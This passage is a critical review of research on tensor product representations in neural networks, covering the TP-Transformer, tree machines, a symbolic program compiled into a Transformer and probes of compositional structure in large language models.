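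An improved score for the TP-Transformer can't show that the network benefited from having roles, because it may have benefited from the extra multiplication instead. Ordinary attention only adds the gathered values together, while the TP-Transformer's layer also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Schlag and colleagues point out that this lets the layer compute more complicated functions. They also note the resemblance to gates, which many networks use to turn parts of a signal up or down. When the binding is entry by entry, multiplying by a role vector is the same arithmetic as applying a gate.

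One way to check is to look for signs that the TP-Transformer computes its answers more compositionally. Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) did this in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* by giving trained versions of both networks expressions such as (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)/x<sub>3</sub>, with a digit for each x. If a network computes the numerator separately, its internal vector for the plus sign should reflect the sum. Two problems whose numerators equal 1 and 2 should then have closer plus-sign vectors than two problems whose numerators equal 1 and 3.

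Both networks showed this pattern to almost the same degree. The correlation between the distances and the differences in partial results was 0.310 for the TP-Transformer and 0.314 for the ordinary Transformer. When the researchers compared the vectors with the results of *other* operations in the same problem, the correlations fell to 0.122 and 0.167. So the ordinary Transformer had learned to evaluate parts of an expression separately without built-in roles, although Russin and colleagues expected that neither network did so perfectly.

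The TP-Transformer scored much higher on the dataset's mixed arithmetic problems, with 83% against 61%, but it had trained for 1.7 million steps and the ordinary Transformer for 700,000. On the researchers' own test expressions, neither design was consistently better. For x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> × x<sub>3</sub>, the TP-Transformer got 92% right and the ordinary one 38%. When the same expression appeared as the numerator of a fraction, the ordinary Transformer did better, with 98.5% against 89.5%. These results suggest that neither network had learned the order of operations as a general rule.

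The founders' claim is mostly about learning from limited data, so these results don't refute it. Built-in structure helps least when training data is as plentiful as the 120 million problems used here. In the copying task, part of the structured network's advantage was that it needed fewer examples. A fairer trial on mathematics would compare the two designs at a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand problems per category, as well as at two million.

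### Stories with withheld names

*Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (Schlag and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports the most direct test of new combinations on a larger task. It uses bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks built on short artificial stories. In one task, Mary goes to the kitchen, other people go elsewhere, and the network has to output Mary's location.

Their network stores each fact as a tensor product of three vectors, for the person, the relation and the thing related. "Mary went to the kitchen" becomes

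$$\text{Mary} \otimes \text{is-at} \otimes \text{kitchen}$$

and the network adds this to its memory. To answer "Where is Mary?", it computes vectors for Mary and for the relation from the question and uses them to unbind the place. If Mary later goes to the garden, the network first unbinds her old location, so that it can remove the outdated fact as it adds the new one. The change to the memory is

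$$\text{Mary} \otimes \text{is-at} \otimes (\text{garden} - \text{kitchen})$$

The designers built in these operations, but the network has to learn the vectors, which in practice are noisier than the labels suggest. If it learns vectors for people that don't depend on what the people are doing, it can combine a person with a relation in which that person never appeared during training.

To test this, Schlag and Schmidhuber took eight of the tasks and added stories about five new people. Alex appeared in the training stories for all eight tasks, Glenn for six, Jordan for four, Mike for two and Logan for one. The original four names still appeared in every task, so the network had many examples from which to learn each task. The test covered all 40 combinations of new name and task, 19 of which were missing from training.

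The network was highly accurate on combinations it hadn't seen in training. According to Smolensky and colleagues, its lead over the previous best system grew as the fraction of tasks with a given name shrank. This is better evidence for the founders' claim than the mathematics scores, since the advantage was largest where the test required the most generalization. The result also comes from outside the founders' group. Schlag and Schmidhuber, at a Swiss laboratory, published it a year before the TP-Transformer paper they wrote with Smolensky.

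On the standard version of bAbI, Schlag and Schmidhuber trained a single network on all 20 tasks, and it got an average of 1.34% of questions wrong. The next best network in the comparison averaged 6.4%, and the original Differentiable Neural Computer, which learns to read and write a separate memory, averaged 12.8%. They warn that the comparison with the Differentiable Neural Computer is inconclusive because it read one word at a time and had to learn which words belonged together, while their network received whole sentences. A version of their network that read word by word solved many of the tasks but not all.

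They also removed parts of the network to see which ones mattered. With only the operation that replaces an old fact with a new one, the network failed 8 of the 20 tasks, where failure means an error rate above 5%. Adding an operation that also stores each fact in reverse (if John is left of Mary, then Mary is right of John) reduced the failures to one. This shows that the choice of memory operations matters, but because both versions use TPRs, it doesn't show whether another kind of memory with equally suitable operations would have done as well.

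The benchmark also suits the method unusually well, because its stories consist of people, objects and places in simple relations, which a product of three vectors can store. Two years earlier, Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, had used examples from bAbI to work out how TPRs could support logical inference. bAbI is therefore a reasonable test of whether a network can *learn* to use such encodings, but results on it are weaker evidence about stories whose entities and relations are unclear.

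### Programs and summaries

In *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) built a network that turns a problem stated in English into a short program. One problem asks for the number that gives 88 when 20 is subtracted from 60 percent of it. The correct program adds 20 and 88, divides 60 by 100, and divides the first result by the second, which gives 180.

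The network has an encoder, which reads the problem, and a decoder, which writes the program one command at a time. The encoder binds a filler to a role for each word and adds up the results. The decoder treats its internal state as a TPR for a whole command, such as "add, 20, 88", and unbinds the operation and its arguments.

This study has the most informative ablations of the group, meaning experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. Chen and colleagues replaced the encoder, the decoder or both with standard LSTMs. They tested the results on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, and AlgoLisp, a set of programming problems whose solutions are in the language Lisp:

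| Network | MathQA, exact program | AlgoLisp, all tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder and decoder | 66.97% | 76.83% |
| TPR encoder only | 68.84% | 77.67% |
| TPR decoder only | 68.21% | 84.44% |
| TPR encoder and decoder | 71.89% | 93.48% |
| Rival with a tree-building decoder | not tested | 92.98% |

(The AlgoLisp figures leave out faulty test problems.)

Each component helped, and they helped most together. The decoder may have helped simply because it takes fewer steps. A standard decoder writes a program one symbol at a time, so it needs more than a hundred steps to write a solution with 55 commands, and it can make a mistake at any of them. The TPR decoder needs only 55 steps because it writes a whole command at each one. An ordinary network that did the same might gain much of this advantage without tensor products.

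This can't explain the encoder's contribution. With the TPR decoder in place, replacing the standard encoder with the TPR encoder raised the AlgoLisp score by nine points. But the more structured version again had more components, since the TPR encoder contains two LSTMs, one for fillers and one for roles, where a standard encoder has one. A control with two LSTMs and no binding would have helped to separate the effect of the structure from that of the extra LSTM.

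The size of the reported gain depends heavily on the baseline. Microsoft Research announced an improvement on MathQA from 59%, the original published score of an LSTM network, to 72%. When Chen and colleagues searched extensively for better settings for the LSTM, it reached 66.97%, so tuning alone provided about three fifths of the improvement. On a second measure, which runs the program and checks the final answer, the TPR network was less than two points ahead of the tuned LSTM.

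For AlgoLisp, Microsoft Research reported an improvement from 77% to 93%, but the rival with the tree-building decoder had reached 92.98%. That model also builds structure into its output, though in a different way, so the AlgoLisp results support giving a network some knowledge of what programs look like but provide hardly any reason to prefer TPRs for doing so. The tables also include no Transformer, although Transformers were already the leading design for language.

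Smolensky and colleagues also cite two tasks that use natural text and images. In *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) adapted the TP-Transformer to write summaries. Smolensky and colleagues report that it set a new record, as did another TPR network for image captions. These results show that networks with explicit roles can handle messy material and aren't limited to artificial puzzles. But they are weak evidence about compositional generalization, because a good summary depends on much besides combining familiar parts in new ways, and nobody controlled which combinations were new.

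These records are now historical, because none of the tasks needs a specially structured network any more. The bAbI tasks were close to solved even in 2018, when an earlier network's best runs averaged 0.5% errors with separate training for each task. General-purpose language models now answer questions about stories, write summaries and produce much longer programs, and one has reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The comparison between designs is still of interest, but the networks compared were small. The full TP-Transformer had 49.1 million weights, while the language model in *CompoWorld* has 35 billion, about 700 times as many. A two-point advantage at the smaller size could grow, shrink or vanish at the larger one.

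### What tuning does for ordinary Transformers

If the ordinary networks in these comparisons were poorly tuned, part of the apparent benefit of structure comes from more careful tuning of the structured networks. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed how large the effect of tuning can be. Schmidhuber also co-wrote the story and TP-Transformer papers, so the warning doesn't come from an opponent of structured networks.

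They retrained Transformers on tests where earlier ones had failed badly. In one test, PCFG, a network has to carry out chains of operations on lists, such as copying a list and then reversing it. In CFQ, it has to translate English questions into database queries. Lake and Baroni also used the other two tests, SCAN and COGS. The middle column below shows results for a standard design with better training and settings, and the last column shows the best result after the design was also changed.

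| Test | Earlier Transformer | Better training | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35% | 80% | 81% |
| PCFG, longer chains | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72% | 87% | 96% |
| SCAN, outputs longer than 26 commands | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| CFQ, very different combinations | 19% | 20% | 20% |

On COGS, nearly all the improvement came from changes in training. Researchers commonly stop training when a network no longer improves on problems like those it trained on, but on COGS, networks reach 100% on such problems early, while their accuracy on new combinations is still rising. Turning off this early stopping in the original code raised the score from 35% to 65%. With the old setup, a different random starting point also reduced the score to 2.5%.

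A swing of that size is far bigger than any advantage reported for the TP-Transformer, so its lead on the harder mathematics problems is doubtful. Its 2.4-point lead on familiar kinds of problem may well be real, since scores on those vary much less than scores on new combinations.

Csordás and colleagues also trained Transformers on two individual categories of the Mathematics Dataset. In one, which involves finding the digit in a given place of a number, a standard Transformer scored 12% and the best design 75%. One can't compare these scores with the TP-Transformer's, because Schlag and colleagues trained a single network on all 56 categories at once. Csordás and colleagues showed that a comparison means little unless both networks are tuned with equal care, but they didn't test any network with TPRs, so they didn't show that a well-tuned ordinary Transformer matches a TP-Transformer.

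The design changes in the last column also build in structure. One of them gives the network the distance between two words instead of each word's absolute position. The reasoning is that a word's meaning seldom depends on its place in a document but often depends on its neighbours. Smolensky's neighbour-based roles for the English past tense rest on the same idea. On SCAN, networks given absolute positions learn to stop at the places where training outputs ended, and using relative positions largely prevents this.

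The other change is to use the same weights in every layer. Suppose a task requires a chain of operations, and a network carries out one per layer, in order. With separate weights, each layer learns only the operations that occurred at that stage in training, much like the unit that recognized "lock" only on the left. Sharing the weights makes every operation available at every stage. Without using role vectors, this builds in a bias close to the one the founders want for their third generation.

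The results of Csordás and colleagues thus support building structure into networks, but weaken the case for TPRs in particular. Building in the right structure raised accuracy on longer PCFG chains by 20 points beyond what better training achieved. But that structure was simpler than a TPR, and the TPR studies never tested it as an alternative. Comparing a TP-Transformer that has relative positions and shared layers with an ordinary Transformer that has both would show whether explicit roles add anything.

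There is room for networks with explicit roles and fillers to generalize better. The original SCAN length test limits training outputs to 22 commands, which happens to exclude some combinations from training. These combinations make up 80% of the test. The best tuned networks scored 20%, as expected if they had learned to handle length but got every missing combination wrong. On the part of CFQ that makes the combinations in training and testing as different as possible, accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever the researchers changed. Csordás and colleagues concluded that solving SCAN still required a way to recombine known parts without having seen an example. Explicit roles and fillers are supposed to provide this, so a large gain on either test would be much stronger evidence for them than a gain of a few points on mathematics problems.

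## Can networks handle structures within structures?

The networks that copied digits, solved mathematics problems and answered questions about stories bound words or digits to roles, but they had no operations for putting one structure inside another. In 2022 Smolensky and colleagues planned a third generation of networks that would have such operations, a built-in bias toward using the separation of fillers and roles, and processing that optimizes over grammatical constraints. Members of the group have since built networks with the embedding operations and the bias, though mostly for artificial problems. They have also worked out how to set a Transformer's weights by hand so that it executes a symbolic program exactly.

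### A role for every position in a tree

Multiplying out the earlier formula for [un [lock able]] gives

$$\text{un} \otimes L + \text{lock} \otimes L \otimes R + \text{able} \otimes R \otimes R$$

The role of "lock" is therefore L ⊗ R, which stands for the left child of the right child. Such roles are recursive, because combining any role with L or R gives the role for a position one level deeper. But deeper positions get longer roles, so one can't simply add the terms.

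In *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) get around this by fixing a maximum depth. Every position down to that depth has its own role vector, and these vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. A tree with two branches at each node and a maximum depth of D has 2<sup>D+1</sup> − 1 positions, or seven when D is 2.

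One can name each position by the path from the root, so that RL means "go right, then left". In the simplest case, each role vector has a single 1, and each column of the grid belongs to one position. With lock = (1, 2) and able = (3, 1) as before, and un = (2, 5), the encoding of [un [lock able]] is

| | Root | L | R | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
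| Second number | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

To extract the right-hand subtree, one moves the contents of RL to L, of RR to R and of R to the root, and discards everything else. This leaves (1, 2) at L and (3, 1) at R, which is [lock able]. In general,

$$\text{right}(T) = \sum_x f_{Rx} \otimes r_x$$

where x runs over all paths short enough to fit, r<sub>x</sub> is the role for path x, and f<sub>Rx</sub> is the filler one reaches by going right and then following x. Every entry of the result is a weighted sum of entries in the original, so a fixed matrix can do the whole job. A second matrix extracts the left-hand subtree. Two more move a pair of trees down one level so that they can hang from a new root, which may hold a word of its own. Programmers know these operations as car, cdr and cons, from the language Lisp.

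Extracting and joining parts can turn the structure for one meaning of "unlockable" into the structure for the other in six operations. The first two extract "un" and [lock able] from [un [lock able]], and the next two extract "lock" and "able" from [lock able]. The last two join "un" to "lock" and then join the result to "able", which gives [[un lock] able].

The matrices act only on the roles, not the fillers, so they move "lock", "fasten" or an unfamiliar word in exactly the same way. A network that can change its trees only through these matrices starts with much of the consistency that a second-generation network had to learn.

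### The Differentiable Tree Machine

The network still has to learn which operations to apply, to which trees and in what order. Soulos and colleagues call their design the Differentiable Tree Machine. It works as follows:

1. The input tree goes into a memory.
2. A learned matrix compresses each tree in memory into a short vector, and a Transformer layer reads these vectors.
3. The layer gives each of the three operations a weight, and the three weights add up to 1. It also weights the trees in memory as inputs to each operation, and produces a vector for a new root word.
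4. The machine carries out all three operations, blends the results according to the weights, and adds the blended tree to the memory.
5. These steps repeat a fixed number of times, and the last tree is the output.

The tree produced at each step is

$$w_1\,\text{left}(T_1) + w_2\,\text{right}(T_2) + w_3\big(\text{join}(T_3, T_4) + s \otimes r_{\text{root}}\big)$$

Here w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and w<sub>3</sub> are the weights of the operations, T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>4</sub> are blends of the trees in memory, and s is the new root word.

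Blending makes it possible to train the machine by small adjustments. Suppose the memory holds only [lock able] and the correct output is "able". If "left" has a weight of 0.6 and "right" a weight of 0.4, the root of the result holds

$$0.6 \times (1, 2) + 0.4 \times (3, 1) = (1.8,\ 1.6)$$

With equal weights it would hold (2, 1.5), which is closer to the vector for "able", (3, 1). This improvement can be calculated during training and used to keep moving weight from "left" to "right". If the machine performed only the operation with the larger weight, a shift from 0.6 to 0.55 would change nothing, so there would be no signal for which way to adjust the weights.

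Soulos and colleagues tested how much blending mattered by making the machine choose discretely during training, using a standard method for training networks that make such choices. Average accuracy on the training examples fell from 100% to under 9% when the machine had to choose single trees, and to zero when it had to choose single operations. Yet without these constraints, the machine had largely stopped blending by the end of training, with nearly all the weight at each step going to one operation and one tree.

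The trained machine therefore runs a discrete Lisp-like program. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly call it an implementation of a symbolic system. Its in-between states were useful earlier, during training, because they made it possible to find the program. This is good evidence that continuity helps a network learn symbolic operations, although there are other ways to search for discrete programs. The result does not support the founders' claim, which they base on French pronunciation, that thinking itself needs structures that come in degrees.

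The length of the program is also fixed in advance. *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024) says the machine runs for 12 to 28 steps, with a different Transformer layer for each. Soulos and colleagues chose these numbers by working out the fewest steps each task required and adding some extra, so they already had a fair idea of the solution.

### New words and deeper trees

Three of the four test tasks involved sentences. In one, the machine turned the tree for a sentence such as "some crocodile washed our happy thin donkey" into a logical form with the verb first, or did the reverse. Each task had 10,000 training examples, with at most two adjectives per sentence. One test used adjectives that never occurred in training. Another used sentences with three or four adjectives, which made the trees deeper.

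The machine averaged 100% on both tests in all three sentence tasks, while an ordinary Transformer averaged 0%. Soulos and colleagues also tried an LSTM and two networks designed for trees. None of these got any sentences with new adjectives right, and the best score on deeper trees was 19%.

The fourth task was to extract part of a tree by following a sequence of left and right moves, with the whole sequence given as a single symbol. The machine scored 94% with new words and 93% on deeper trees, while the other models scored at most 66% and 74%. However, it got only 95% of the training examples right, while the other models got all of them right.

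The scores of zero on new words understate what the other networks can do. The tree machine can move a word's vector to the output without having learned anything about the word. A Transformer normally picks each output word from a list, and training does not teach it to pick a word that was never a correct answer. A Transformer with a built-in way to copy words from its input would have been a more informative comparison. Soulos and colleagues also left out runs of the tree machine that failed to reach 90% on the training examples.

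A better comparison comes from the paper's own ablation, in which the machine learned the matrices for left, right and join instead of having them built in. Accuracy on new words stayed at 99%, but accuracy on deeper trees fell from 100% to 35%. The network could have learned the designers' matrices, which would have solved the task perfectly, but training didn't find them. This is probably because the training trees never filled the deepest positions, just as the earlier unit failed because it was trained with "lock" only on the left.

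To turn a logical form into a passive sentence, the machine must add the words "was" and "by". None of the three operations seems able to add words, but the machine learned by itself to do it by combining them. It takes the right child of a tree that has only a left child, which gives an empty tree. It then joins two empty trees under a root that is the new word, so the result is that word alone.

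### Storing only what is there

A grid with one column per tree position roughly doubles in size with each level of depth. At depth 14 it has 32,767 columns. With 64 numbers per word, a single tree takes about 2.1 million numbers, even if it contains only three words. The matrix that compresses each tree for the Transformer layer must also be large, and it held most of the machine's 72 million weights.

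Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, store only the occupied positions, as a list of vectors with addresses. Each address is a binary number, which one reads from right to left, with 0 for left and 1 for right. A final 1 marks the end of the path:

| Word in [un [lock able]] | Path | Binary address | Ordinary number |
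|---|---|---|---|
| un | L | 10 | 2 |
| lock | RL | 101 | 5 |
| able | RR | 111 | 7 |

To extract the right-hand subtree, the program keeps the addresses that end in 1, except the root's, and deletes the final 1. The address of "lock" changes from 101 to 10 and the address of "able" from 111 to 11, which puts them at L and R. To join two trees, the program adds a digit instead. Computers can add and delete digits much faster than they can multiply large matrices.

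Blending tends to undo the saving because the weight on "join" never reaches exactly zero, so low-weight copies of other trees gradually fill the empty positions. The new machine therefore keeps only the strongest entries in each tree, for example the top 1,024. It also replaces the large compression matrix with attention over the occupied positions.

On the task with active sentences, these changes cut the number of weights from 72 million to about one million and memory use from 12.3 to 1.8 gigabytes, and made the machine run 34 times faster. But average accuracy on deeper trees fell from 100% to 86%.

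Mathematically, the list is still a TPR, but each role vector contains a single 1, which makes the list a set of slots. Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up one of the original reasons for using TPRs, that similar roles could help a network generalize from one position to another. In practice, the 2023 machine had already given this up, since its role vectors were also at right angles to each other. In both machines, any generalization across positions comes from the built-in operations, not from similarity between roles.

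### Where the tree machine fails

The sparse machine can also process ordinary sequences. Each word starts as a tree with a single node, and the machine joins these into larger trees. This allowed Soulos and colleagues to test it on SCAN, the benchmark for translating commands into actions. They compared it with a standard Transformer, a Transformer that Csordás and colleagues redesigned with relative positions and shared layers, and a hybrid called NQG, in which a neural network learns a grammar.

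| SCAN test | Transformer | Redesigned Transformer | NQG | Tree machine, best of five runs | Tree machine, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of command | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Word seen in one training example | 8% | 11% | 100% | 99% | 51% |
| Word never seen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 80% |
| Longer outputs | 7% | 19% | 100% | 75% | 34% |
| Withheld pattern of words | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 19% |
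| Very different combinations | 2% | 1% | 100% | 3% | 2% |

Soulos and colleagues say that their machine generalizes robustly across the widest variety of tests. The best runs support this, but the averages are much lower. Some runs got stuck during training and never learned even the training examples well. On the test with a withheld pattern, the average was 19% and the best score was 95%, which suggests that one run succeeded and the other four failed completely. When results vary this much between runs, reporting the best one makes a design look much better than its average would.

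Tuning alone hadn't given ordinary Transformers such a large gain on longer outputs. But the designers had written a parser that turned SCAN's outputs into trees, and the machine learned to produce these trees. When they arranged the output words in a generic tree that didn't reflect the structure of the commands, the best run scored 6%, so the machine couldn't discover the structure it needed for longer commands on its own.

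The last row of the table is more damaging because the tree machine did no better than ordinary Transformers on a test close to what the Compositionality Principle is about. For this test, researchers choose training and test examples that contain the same words equally often but combine them as differently as possible. The machine's tree operations work for any tree, but a Transformer controls when they are used, and this control may fail on unfamiliar combinations. Soulos and colleagues say that their design encourages compositional generalization without strictly enforcing it.

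NQG's perfect score on this test seems to favour hybrids, but NQG got only 45% on familiar sentences in the task with active sentences and logical forms. The researchers left it out of a task that involves translating programs from one programming language to another, because it would have needed more than a week of computing. The sparse tree machine handled that task. When models were trained only on variables named x and y and then tested with one renamed to z, the sparse tree machine got 61% right in its best run and 43% on average, while both Transformers scored 3%.

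The tree machine had more difficulty with GeoQuery, a set of real questions in ordinary English that a network has to turn into database queries, with only about 500 training examples. It got 73% of familiar kinds of question right, against 88% for the standard Transformer. On questions with patterns withheld from training, it got 20% and the Transformer 79%. With so few examples, the result is weak evidence of how the machine would do on natural language with ample data, but built-in structure was supposed to improve learning from limited data.

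The successes with new words on SCAN also depended on giving each word a random vector and never adjusting it. A network trained this way makes no use of the similarity between words such as "lock" and "fasten", which the founders count as a chief benefit of continuity. The tree machine shows that a network can learn to manipulate nested structures through continuous adjustments, but not yet that it can do so while also learning which words are alike.

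### Optimizing over grammatical constraints

The third generation was also meant to process language by optimization, as harmonic grammars do. The tree machines don't work this way, since they select operations one at a time.

In 2022 the founders could name only one initial step, a 2019 model by Lalisse and Smolensky that infers missing facts in a knowledge graph, which is a network of entities linked by relations. The model lets the vectors for entities and relations adapt to the facts around them. The vector for "plays", for example, might differ between facts about a pianist and facts about a footballer. According to Smolensky and colleagues, this can improve inference. The model is still far from using a grammar of weighted constraints to understand or write sentences.

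### A symbolic program compiled into a Transformer

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) write a symbolic program and then calculate the weights of a Transformer that executes it.

The program performs a task called templatic generation, in which a network sees one worked example and has to continue the pattern. If the example turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the network should turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". A language model could use its knowledge of English here, so the researchers concentrate on meaningless symbols. In their main case, the example turns B C V D E into D E V B C, so F G V J K L should become J K L V F G. The template turns x V y into y V x, where x and y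 can be strings of any length.

They write the program in PSL (Production System Language). A PSL program is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The rules read and change a small record attached to every symbol. After some parsing rules have run, the records for the new question include the following:

| Symbol | F | G | V | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | x | x | V | y | y | y |
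| First in its field? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The parsing rules use repetition to distinguish the fixed parts of the template from the strings it moves. V occurs in both the example's question and the new question, so it must be fixed. B C and D E occur in both the example's question and its answer, so they must be strings that move.

The program then writes the answer one symbol at a time:

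1. The example's answer begins with y, so the program writes the first symbol of y in the new question, which is J.
2. The next symbol in the same field is K, so it writes K, and then L in the same way.
3. The field y is now complete. In the example's answer V comes next, so the program writes V.
4. After V comes x, so it writes F and then G.

Paraphrased, the rule behind step 2 is to copy the symbol at a position in the new question if that position comes right after a copy of the current symbol and isn't the first in its field. When the current symbol is L, no position meets these conditions, so the rules for starting a new field apply instead. The full program has 24 rules for parsing and seven for writing the answer.

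A compiler turns each rule into one layer of a Transformer, by way of an intermediate symbolic language. The rule's condition becomes a match between a query and a key, and its action becomes a value vector. Suppose the network has just written J. The query from that position encodes three requirements: the preceding symbol is J, the position belongs to the new question, and it isn't the first in its field. Every variable has its own block of units, with a single 1 marking its value, so multiplying a query by a key counts the requirements that the key meets. The key for K meets all three, while the key for G meets only two because the symbol before G is F. The layer attends only to a position whose key meets every requirement, so it attends to K, and K's value vector overwrites the record at J's position. The network then produces K.

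These records are TPRs, with variables as roles and their values as fillers. Unlike an ordinary Transformer, the network uses all-or-nothing attention, has one head per layer, and does no further processing between attention layers. It also resets every variable to a single clear value after each layer. One of the parsing rules has to look ahead in the prompt, which the usual language model cannot do.

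The compiled network handles only limited nesting. Symbols belong to fields, fields to questions or answers, and questions and answers to the example or the new case. But a field cannot contain another field, so the network has a fixed number of levels and no recursion. Smolensky and colleagues leave recursion and combining several templates to future work. The tree machines handle nesting better.

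### What a network can compute and what it can learn

Smolensky and colleagues also prove that PSL is Turing universal, which means that PSL programs can calculate any function a computer can. Since the compiler turns PSL programs into networks, the networks can calculate recursive functions too. One would write a PSL program that simulates a general-purpose computer, and the simulated computer would do the recursion.

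So the basic operations of this kind of Transformer don't rule out exact symbolic processing, though critics of neural networks had often supposed they did. But universality is an idealization, because a general-purpose computer needs unlimited memory and a real network has a fixed number of positions. Universality also doesn't imply efficiency, since a simulated computer may need an enormous number of steps. Nor is it unique to the founders' approach, because Pérez and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that Transformers with all-or-nothing attention are universal.

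Smolensky and colleagues stress the more basic limit that their work concerns "computability, and not learnability". They chose every weight, so the compiled network doesn't show whether training would produce such weights.

Their own experiments suggest that ordinary training doesn't easily produce this ability. They trained several small networks from scratch on about 280,000 templatic problems. A small GPT-style Transformer got 99.97% right on new problems of familiar kinds. It got 69% right when the strings to be moved had seven symbols instead of at most four, 22% when there were seven strings to arrange instead of at most four, and less than 1% when the strings consisted of symbols it had seen only in trivial copying exercises. The compiled program's rules mention no particular symbols except the markers for questions and answers, so they treat all other symbols alike. The trained network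 had evidently learned something much more closely tied to the symbols in its training data.

The ordinary Transformer and the compiled one have different designs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Smolensky and colleagues describe a closer test, in which Friedman and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers with a discrete design very similar to the compiled one's and with weights that can be translated into readable programs. The networks learned simple tasks but struggled with long inputs, and their programs were seldom compact. All-or-nothing attention probably makes training harder because a small change to a weight usually doesn't change the output, which is also why the tree machine failed without blending.

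The tree machine with learned matrices had the same problem on a smaller scale. The right weights existed, but training didn't find them. Building in the operations solved this for deeper trees, but the Transformer still had to learn to choose among them, and this learned part failed on very different combinations. Large language models have far more varied training than any of these networks. Smolensky and colleagues offer their compiled mechanisms as hypotheses about what such models might have learned. They write that finding these mechanisms in trained models would vindicate symbolic theory, because the symbolic processing would have been learned from data rather than designed.

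## How compositional are today's large language models?

In their 2022 proposal, Smolensky and colleagues argued that Transformers are only partly compositional because they compute links between words without storing those links in any vector. Researchers can test how compositional a model is by looking for parts inside its vectors, or by giving it new combinations of familiar parts. Large language models' vectors have turned out to be more compositional than their behaviour.

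### Fitting a formula to a network's vectors

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called DISCOVER to test whether ordinary networks learn tensor product representations (TPRs) on their own. The first example is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. Its encoder turns a list such as Q M Z into one vector, E. Its decoder receives only E and writes Z M Q. Ten copies of the network each reversed every list in a test set correctly, so E must record which letters are in the list and where.

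DISCOVER tests a hypothesis about how E does this:

1. The researchers choose a role scheme, which is a guess about the positions the network distinguishes.
2. They write down a formula for the vector of any list, with a learned linear transformation W and a constant vector b:

$$E_{\text{TPR}} = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

3. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the network's own.
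4. They replace the encoder with the formula, feed its vectors to the original decoder, and count how often the decoder still writes the whole answer correctly.

The result depended on the roles. Numbering the letters from the left worked badly, while numbering them from the right worked almost perfectly, which makes sense for a network that has to output the last letter first. The best scheme used both numbers, so that Q in Q M Z is first from the left and third from the right. With these bidirectional roles, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. Giving all letters the same role, which ignores their order, failed for these networks but worked well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter.

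The formula could easily have failed, because it is much more constrained than a neural network. If the roles are positions from the left, for example, the vectors for four lists must satisfy

$$E(\text{QMZ}) - E(\text{QS}) + E(\text{VS}) = E(\text{VMZ})$$

because Q in first place and S in second place cancel out. Nothing forces a trained network to obey such equations. Having more numbers to adjust didn't guarantee a good fit either. Roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than bidirectional roles, although there were 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional ones. McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks. With bidirectional roles, the average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the twelve cases and over 99% in the others.

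However, a good fit doesn't show exactly which roles the network uses. A formula with bidirectional roles can fit a network that only counts from the left, by giving the same vector to all roles with the same left-hand position. DISCOVER also can't distinguish TPRs from several other ways of binding fillers to roles, because those are special cases of the same formula. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that a network uses fillers and roles than of which ones it uses.

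### What a full stop encodes

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method under another name in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. It fit networks that copied digits very well. But four networks that encoded ordinary sentences behaved largely as if they stored an unordered bag of words, with some incomplete information about structure. The evidence for TPRs in networks trained on real language was therefore weak at that time.

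The 2026 study covers seven language models with published weights: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. These models have no single vector for a sentence. The vector for each word or punctuation mark can draw only on the text up to that point, so the full stop's vector is the first that can draw on the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. It always reconstructed simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", word for word. It typically did the same for over 85% of short lists of nouns and over 50% of more complex sentences.

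They then replaced the decoder's input vectors with ones computed from a fitted formula. The decoder still reconstructed every simple sentence when the formula used the roles subject, verb and object. For lists, bidirectional roles worked about as well as the models' own vectors. They also worked well for complex sentences, and clearly better than roles based on grammatical position. The full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order. This structure is compositional, but much flatter than the nested structures that the founders of neurocompositional computing care about.

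These experiments show that another network can extract the information, but the language model itself might not use it.

### Six tasks inside GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks that a simple symbolic program could perform. The model had to do arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, draw conclusions from pairs of premises, and predict the output of short Python programs. It also had to rewrite sentences in the passive, in the present tense and as questions.

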